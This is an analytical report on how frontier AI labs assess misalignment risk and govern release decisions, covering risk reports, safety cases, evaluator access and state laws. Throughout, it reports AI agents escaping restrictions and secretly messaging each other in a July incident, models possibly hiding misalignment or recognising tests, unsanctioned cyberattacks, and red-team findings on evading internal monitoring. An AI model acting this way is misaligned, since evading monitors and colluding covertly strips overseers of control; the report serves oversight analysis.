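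Claims 7 and 8 have the least evidence behind them. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, Anthropic's case that it has considered enough threats is essentially that it tried hard to think of them. Anthropic also argues that people who wanted to build misalignment into a model would struggle to evade detection and are unlikely to have a motive. The commentary criticizes both arguments as unsatisfying. The criticism of Claim 7 is more serious, since before July 2026 few people would have listed a thousand agents secretly exchanging messages during a test as a likely danger.

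Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- They may recognise tests more often than it thinks.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

The first and third limitations are especially important because they could weaken several claims at once. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. A model can find gaps in an argument, but its opinion is poor evidence of whether models like it are hiding something.

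In its April risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted to errors that reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". By August it was assessing such models. Its argument about them is more explicit, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's outside assessment of it in October. But the argument's conclusion still depends on claims that Anthropic can't test directly.

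### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI wants to apply this kind of argument earlier, before a lab starts or continues a large reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026 cover technical safeguards, the way the company makes decisions, and the investigation of incidents.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The training team has to explain how it will contain and monitor the model and avoid teaching it bad behaviour. For instance, it uses AI agents to find and repair training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The company must keep tamper-proof records of training, tests and internal use. If staff don't respond to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

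Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must begin pausing every run that depends on that case.

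The dissent report is a sensible defence against the complacency behind the Nimrod's safety case. Before the Hugging Face incident, a dissenter could have asked why OpenAI was confident enough in its estimate of the model's abilities to leave the tests unmonitored. The automatic pause is also useful because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising in the moment how serious an alert is.

The guidelines still don't specify an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

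### Should labs set numerical limits?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI labs claim more understanding in their safety frameworks than they have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay as the three writers' own view. The writers reviewed frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI wrote between 2023 and early 2025. None of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating the probability of a disaster.

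Collman and colleagues want a lab to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate, detect or control a danger. They think the lab should stop if the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has identified, exceeds the expected benefits. Anthropic's 2025 policy made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because the company didn't understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a lab could reasonably leave out a danger after showing that the risk from it was below some threshold, but not because the lab didn't understand it.

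NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would halt. The labs could argue that their own numbers would be guesses, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. A precise figure might also mislead people into thinking that someone had measured the risk.

NASA's own history supports both sides. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The managers' number was a bad guess that encouraged false confidence. But the numbers also exposed a thousandfold disagreement, which might have stayed hidden if both groups had called the risk low.

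Collman and colleagues accept that the first numbers may be guesses, and want labs to show their uncertainty and revise the figures as they learn more. The objection is also much weaker against limits than against estimates. Anthropic would have to guess whether the annual chance of a catastrophe is above one in 1,000, but it could decide today not to accept a chance higher than that.

Even if Anthropic set a limit on risk, it would need a rule for how confident it must be that the risk is below that limit. OpenAI's framework also lacks such a rule. The two readings of Anthropic's words for hidden misalignment gave probabilities of one in 44 and one in 4,000. If the limit were one in 1,000, the company would have to stop on the first reading and could proceed on the second. A strict rule would probably stop Anthropic because of what it doesn't know. Collman and colleagues would welcome that,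 since they think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI with current knowledge. Someone who thinks the real risk is tiny would think that stopping meant giving up a lot for little benefit.

Limits would also give labs a reason to lower their guesses. If an estimate is the product of three uncertain numbers, halving each of them cuts the result to an eighth without any new evidence. A lab can be just as optimistic in words, but a reader would find that harder to spot.

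The August Risk Report partly answers the criticism. In it, Anthropic considered misalignment that it might have missed, asked whether its list of threats was complete, and published the weaknesses in its argument. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, welcomed the disclosure of alarming information that the company could have kept to itself. Collman and colleagues also suspect that commercial pressure keeps labs from assessing their risks honestly. But Anthropic raised its risk rating less than three months before it filed its prospectus, which is some evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always prevent an honest assessment.

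They are still right about the missing numbers. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or what rating would have made Anthropic stop. METR had found that another chapter of the February report, on automated research, did not adequately support its "very low" rating, although it agreed that the risk was very low. Since a rating can be right even when the support for it is inadequate, a reader shouldn't give the rating much weight on its own.

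Anthropic could quantify some parts of its argument now. It could report what share of its models' internal work the monitors cover, how many planted attacks they catch, and how long staff take to respond to an alert. It could also report how long real incidents go unnoticed, which in the worst known case was about seven months. These figures wouldn't give a probability of catastrophe, but Anthropic could set a limit for each in advance and pause if any figure fell outside its limit.

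## Who makes the decision, and how independent are they?

Tests and safety cases inform the decision to proceed, but someone has to accept the remaining risk. At OpenAI, that is the chief executive or a designee. At Anthropic, it is the chief executive together with one senior employee. Neither company normally needs approval from anyone outside its management before releasing a model.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

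OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds, and settles doubtful cases about what the framework covers. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership could remove a member who often advised delay by not renewing the appointment.

Leadership can accept the group's advice, reject it or decide without it. Under OpenAI's framework, the group cannot "filibuster". This rule is sensible in an emergency, when a divided group might delay an urgent shutdown, but it would also let leadership approve a release without waiting for the group.

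OpenAI's board is the main check on the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse them. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, and said the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The committee still depends on management for much of its information, and leadership does not need its agreement in advance.

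OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they might notice if leadership rejected the group's advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release but hasn't committed to disclosing whether the group opposed it.

A board's formal power can also be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about a readiness assessment, but it gives directors a reason to hesitate before overruling Altman on one.

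Leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them. So the person who decides whether Larch meets the standard can also change it, unless the board intervenes.

### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

At Anthropic, internal experts would draft the Risk Report covering Larch, and colleagues would look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether the assessment was adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations.

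The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of the company. A co-founder probably finds it easier than an ordinary employee to tell the chief executive to wait, but also has far more money at stake.

After approving a report, the two executives send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal criticism. The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its members may not directly own shares in the company. The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after management has made it.

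Anthropic makes one important exception. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. A second opinion is useful here because competition is a likely reason for a company to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. But the officer interprets the policy, and so presumably judges whether the argument played "a major role". The exception also doesn't apply if management concludes that the risk is low without relying on that argument.

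On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust three new powers:

- It can require an outside review of a Risk Report, or of some sections of it.
- It must approve the outside reviewers that Anthropic selects.
- It must receive regular briefings on matters such as training, tests and safeguards.

Unless the Trust requests one, the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can determine that the omissions are that serious.

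Anthropic has strict rules on who may review. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. They can criticise Anthropic publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

The timing weakens the review as a check on any particular decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Management may already have acted by then. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

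The Trust can use its new powers to learn more about a decision, but not to veto an ordinary release. Its strongest power is still electing directors, which is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

Anthropic also relies on its staff to notice problems. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance were entitled to it, but they now receive a version with a few redactions because, Anthropic said, some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and at least one recipient of these reports must be an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a member of the board.

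The board must also approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Trust, whereas OpenAI's leadership can approve changes itself.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it named three that might review its response when a model reached a warning level: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

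That year Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google's council is further from the people who build the models, which may make it easier for its members to object, but it is still part of the company that profits from a release.

### The disputed fate of OpenAI's Preparedness team

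Decision-makers also depend on the staff who gather the evidence. OpenAI chose Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead its Preparedness team when it formed the team in 2023. In its original framework, OpenAI made the team responsible for research, tests, monitoring and forecasts of catastrophic risk. The team was also supposed to collect advice from other groups, such as security, and combine everything in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group.

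The team's leadership changed often. OpenAI moved Madry to other research in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. Candela left the role in 2025, and that December OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic early in 2026.

Then OpenAI reorganised the departments around the team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) said that an executive in charge of both safety and research would replace Heidecke.

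OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A merger like this puts safety staff inside research teams, where they may hear about such tests sooner. But an executive responsible for both safety and research has to decide alone how to weigh safety against progress. If the two have separate heads, a serious disagreement is more likely to reach the chief executive or the board.

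In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The change was part of streamlining before a stock-market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

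OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Both accounts describe senior specialists running separate areas, but they differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's 2025 framework assigns no duties to a Preparedness team by name, so disbanding the team wouldn't have broken the framework's rules.

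It matters more whether anyone still assesses the evidence as a whole. The Hugging Face attack combined hacking skill, secret communication between agents and a gap in monitoring. A specialist in any one of these could have missed how dangerous the combination was. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group may now make that overall assessment, but Jain also runs a department, and the group reviews reports that other people write.

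### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

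OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several policy violations, but it didn't give details or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

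Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The researchers deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking a story about Astra's design that made the model harder to monitor, and point out that the leak damaged their own work.

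Their cases differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

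Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and consulted his managers throughout. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI wrote that the researchers had violated "clear policies". The researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule on confidential information but no settled rule on what an outside investigator may see.

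Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without OpenAI's findings. A company may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules. But OpenAI's silence means the remaining staff have to guess what would get them fired. An employee who doubts a test result may now hesitate to discuss it with METR, even if the dismissals were justified.

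The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and wanted OpenAI to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed.

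### The conflict of interest

Different employees set the threshold, design the test and interpret the result, but almost all of them work for the same chief executive. Critics of internal assessments go further, objecting that the same people do all three jobs and also gain from the release.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
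| Design the test | Staff | Staff |
| Interpret the result | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, with criticism from colleagues |
| Accept the remaining risk | The chief executive or a person they designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Step in from outside management | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |

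The chief executive who approves Anthropic's Risk Reports has a very large financial interest in the company. Under Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers, that conflict of interest would disqualify someone from reviewing the reports for the public.

A conflict of interest can distort an assessment even when nobody lies. Suppose staff could reasonably analyse Larch's biology trial in three ways: by counting the people who finished, by counting the steps participants completed, or by leaving out those who gave up early. If Larch is dangerous, each analysis has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one clears Larch would be about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³), and staff who find the most reassuring analysis the most convincing would tend to choose that one. The analyses would share some errors, so the real increase would be smaller.

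A lab can reduce this problem by choosing its methods before it sees the results. OpenAI does this in part by setting warning scores in advance, although its final judgement also depends on other evidence. Anthropic used to go further by having its board approve tests beforehand, but it dropped that requirement in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often. The reason was practical, but the change meant that the board, which is outside management, no longer had to agree to a test before anyone knew the score.

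Even unbiased executives would have a conflict of interest, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose delaying Larch would cost its developer $500 million and remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if the developer is worth $200 billion, it can't lose more than its full value, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so releasing Larch on schedule makes financial sense for its shareholders.

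Anthropic's raised risk rating and OpenAI's Critical verdict on Astra suggest that the labs' leaders don't necessarily reason this way. But those decisions are weak evidence about the models that labs cleared, because outsiders usually see a lab's conclusion but not the choices behind it.

### What insiders do better

Defenders of internal assessment can reply that insiders have better access, act faster and know more. OpenAI's record with Astra supports them. Its experts had the time and the helper agents to develop a working browser attack, while Apollo had only three days with the model. Korbak had helped find out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, which would have been difficult without knowing how OpenAI trained them.

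Speed matters most when something is going wrong, and no regulator could examine the evidence within the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its staff to check a critical security alert. OpenAI's framework also has a fast track for urgent reports to the Safety Advisory Group.

Not all insiders want to go faster. According to Korbak and colleagues' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. People who understand the dangers and will live with the consequences can be a strong internal check if they can speak freely and someone listens. But before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of what one of the company's teams had already seen.

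These are good reasons for insiders to run the tests, but much weaker reasons for them to have the final say. A company's accountants know its finances better than an auditor does, but investors still want the auditor's opinion. Insiders also have an advantage partly because the lab decides how long outsiders can test a model and what they may see.

Technical knowledge matters even less in choosing how much risk to impose on the public, because knowing how Larch works doesn't give an expert special authority to accept a risk for everyone else.

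Anthropic concedes in its own policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether each case was adequate. Until such a body exists, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's case.

The argument from speed also supports letting a lab stop work quickly more than it supports letting it start quickly. A lab could let any senior safety employee halt a model at once, and require someone outside management to agree before work resumes. OpenAI's training guidelines contain the first half of that arrangement, allowing any one of several senior leaders, all of whom work for the company, to stop a run.

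## How much do outside evaluators and the law add?

Outsiders check a lab's work in four main ways. They test a model, review the lab's argument that the model is safe enough, examine how the whole company operates, or grade the lab's published policies. Anyone can grade a published policy, but a tester needs access to the model before its release, and someone checking whether a lab's monitoring works needs access to its source code and engineers. The lab usually decides who gets that access and for how long.

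OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm a safety claim or add evidence about it. Under this definition, the lab makes a claim first and outsiders then assess it. They can find that the claim is wrong, but they are less likely to discover a danger the lab made no claim about.

### Testing the model

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier model Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra succeeded in 63 percent of the challenges rated easy, up from 14 percent for Sol, and in 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, the top group. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings imperfectly predict how difficult a challenge is for a model.

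The UK government's AI Security Institute set a harder task. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the network with a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

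GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version that OpenAI launched in November, broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The original Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while Sol failed every time. The newer model's true success rate on this network is probably above 78 percent, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹²).

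The test conditions made the attacks somewhat easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team would have had most of a day to notice a typical attack.

The AI Security Institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. That is useful confirmation, though OpenAI's definition refers to many hardened systems and Zero Energy is only one. The confirmation also came about three months after the original Astra's release. The institute had published other work on Astra sooner, reporting on 28 September that in simulations the model made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the launch,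 but the public didn't see the Zero Energy results until about two weeks after the launch.

If the institute had concluded that OpenAI's rating was too low, it could have told OpenAI and the public, but it is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. OpenAI had already chosen its highest rating, so an outsider had little to correct. Outside tests would be more valuable in biology and AI self-improvement, where OpenAI judged that Astra fell short of a threshold. Zero Energy provides no evidence about biology and very little about self-improvement.

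Outside testing also adds risk, because more people run the model without its safeguards. The institute has reported that agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of its routine cyber tests. In October it described the security changes it had made since then and the work that remained.

### Reviewing the lab's argument

A reviewer of a Risk Report checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, and its most useful findings have been about the quality of the argument, such as its criticism of the February staff survey. In August, it could also show how close Anthropic's figure of "less than two" was to two, which readers of the public version could not have calculated. It's unclear whether METR's work prompted Anthropic to state in November that it had met its threshold, since the company had the same data.

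Reviewers can also test whether the protections described in an argument work. In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, many of which are described in Anthropic's risk report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but METR judged that none severely undermined the report's major claims. Readers learn much more from that judgment than from a list of weaknesses alone, because they can see which conclusions still hold.

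These reviews have mostly come too late to affect the decisions they concern. METR's review of the August chapter on misalignment appeared in October, after Anthropic had been using the models for months. A critical review can still improve the next report, as long as the next model isn't much more dangerous than the last.

### Assessing the whole company

Testing at release misses models that a lab never releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that avoided this problem by assessing companies regardless of their launch plans. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. They also shared private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

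METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence like a criminal case:

- Means: which harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt those actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the company's safeguards?

METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. The agents lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a company that seriously looked for it should have been able to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

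The Hugging Face attack in July gave that forecast some support. The agents escaped their restrictions, though they didn't begin as a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started them itself. Most of them ran on an internal model, which a company-wide assessment can cover but a system card usually doesn't.

The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could still limit what the report contained by leaving the pilot at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR would not reveal that it had left, so readers can't tell whether any company besides these four started the pilot.

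Companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR flagged this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report therefore gives a reasonable picture of the industry's overall position in early 2026 but doesn't reliably show which company had the weakest protections. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late that year.

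#### OpenAI's internal monitoring

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a narrower exercise, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks working at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the instructions it gave its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

METR found several ways an agent could, in principle, have avoided OpenAI's internal monitoring, and some agent activity that the system did not cover. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR has not checked whether the fixes work.

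OpenAI's staff received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. Some delay is sensible because describing an unfixed weakness could help someone exploit it. In September, OpenAI proposed principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But the exercise covered the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it. By October, outsiders had good evidence about the July system but only OpenAI's own account of its replacement.

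### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The idea is that evaluators inside a company can watch a model develop and talk to the people building it, without waiting for a finished product.

Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such details can include the most informative part, as METR found with the evidence on research speed.

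Anthropic has also chosen SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That could pay for far more testing than non-profits can afford. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the developers. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them.

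OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
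| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

The terms of Apollo Research's work with OpenAI give it some protection against pressure. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

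Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the restrictions on the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings. If the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had been part of this pilot, Transluce could have reported what it found to that committee but not to the public.

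Sam Altman had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says it does not have that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx wants more access because employees "help you find your blind spots." The Hugging Face incident supports this view, since an assessor with a fixed list of documents might never have met the team that saw the early warning signs.

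OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz thought that the assessors were well chosen and the investigations worthwhile, but that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He seems right on both points. The pilots should reveal much more than a three-day pre-release test would, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

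Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising these assessments around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator would try to verify or disprove. A lab would then have to state its claims precisely enough for someone to disprove them. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce's published terms let it take disagreements over access and redactions to the board's committee, but give it no say over whether OpenAI trains or releases a model.

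### Grading from the outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compiled its *AI Safety Index* (2026) without special access, from public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The July edition gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

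No company scored above a C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The comments are more useful than the grades. The reviewers urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company. At Google DeepMind, they couldn't tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

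An index like this can compare promises across companies, which METR deliberately avoided doing, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the promises work. The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and use of outside testers. That ranking used evidence gathered up to 3 June, and the Hugging Face attack came the next month. No published policy would have revealed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring, but someone with access to the monitoring system might have found it.

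### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have made parts of this voluntary practice mandatory by law, mainly by requiring developers to write down their safety procedures, follow them and report the results.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors.

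SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and it generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and critics have already accused OpenAI of violating the law.

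SB 53's most important effect is to make a company's voluntary commitments enforceable. But the company writes those commitments, and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general could take xAI to court for exceeding one of the numerical limits in its framework, but it would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague commitments, even though outside assessors need specific ones.

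An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring annual outside audits and prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York followed a similar course. The state legislature's original RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

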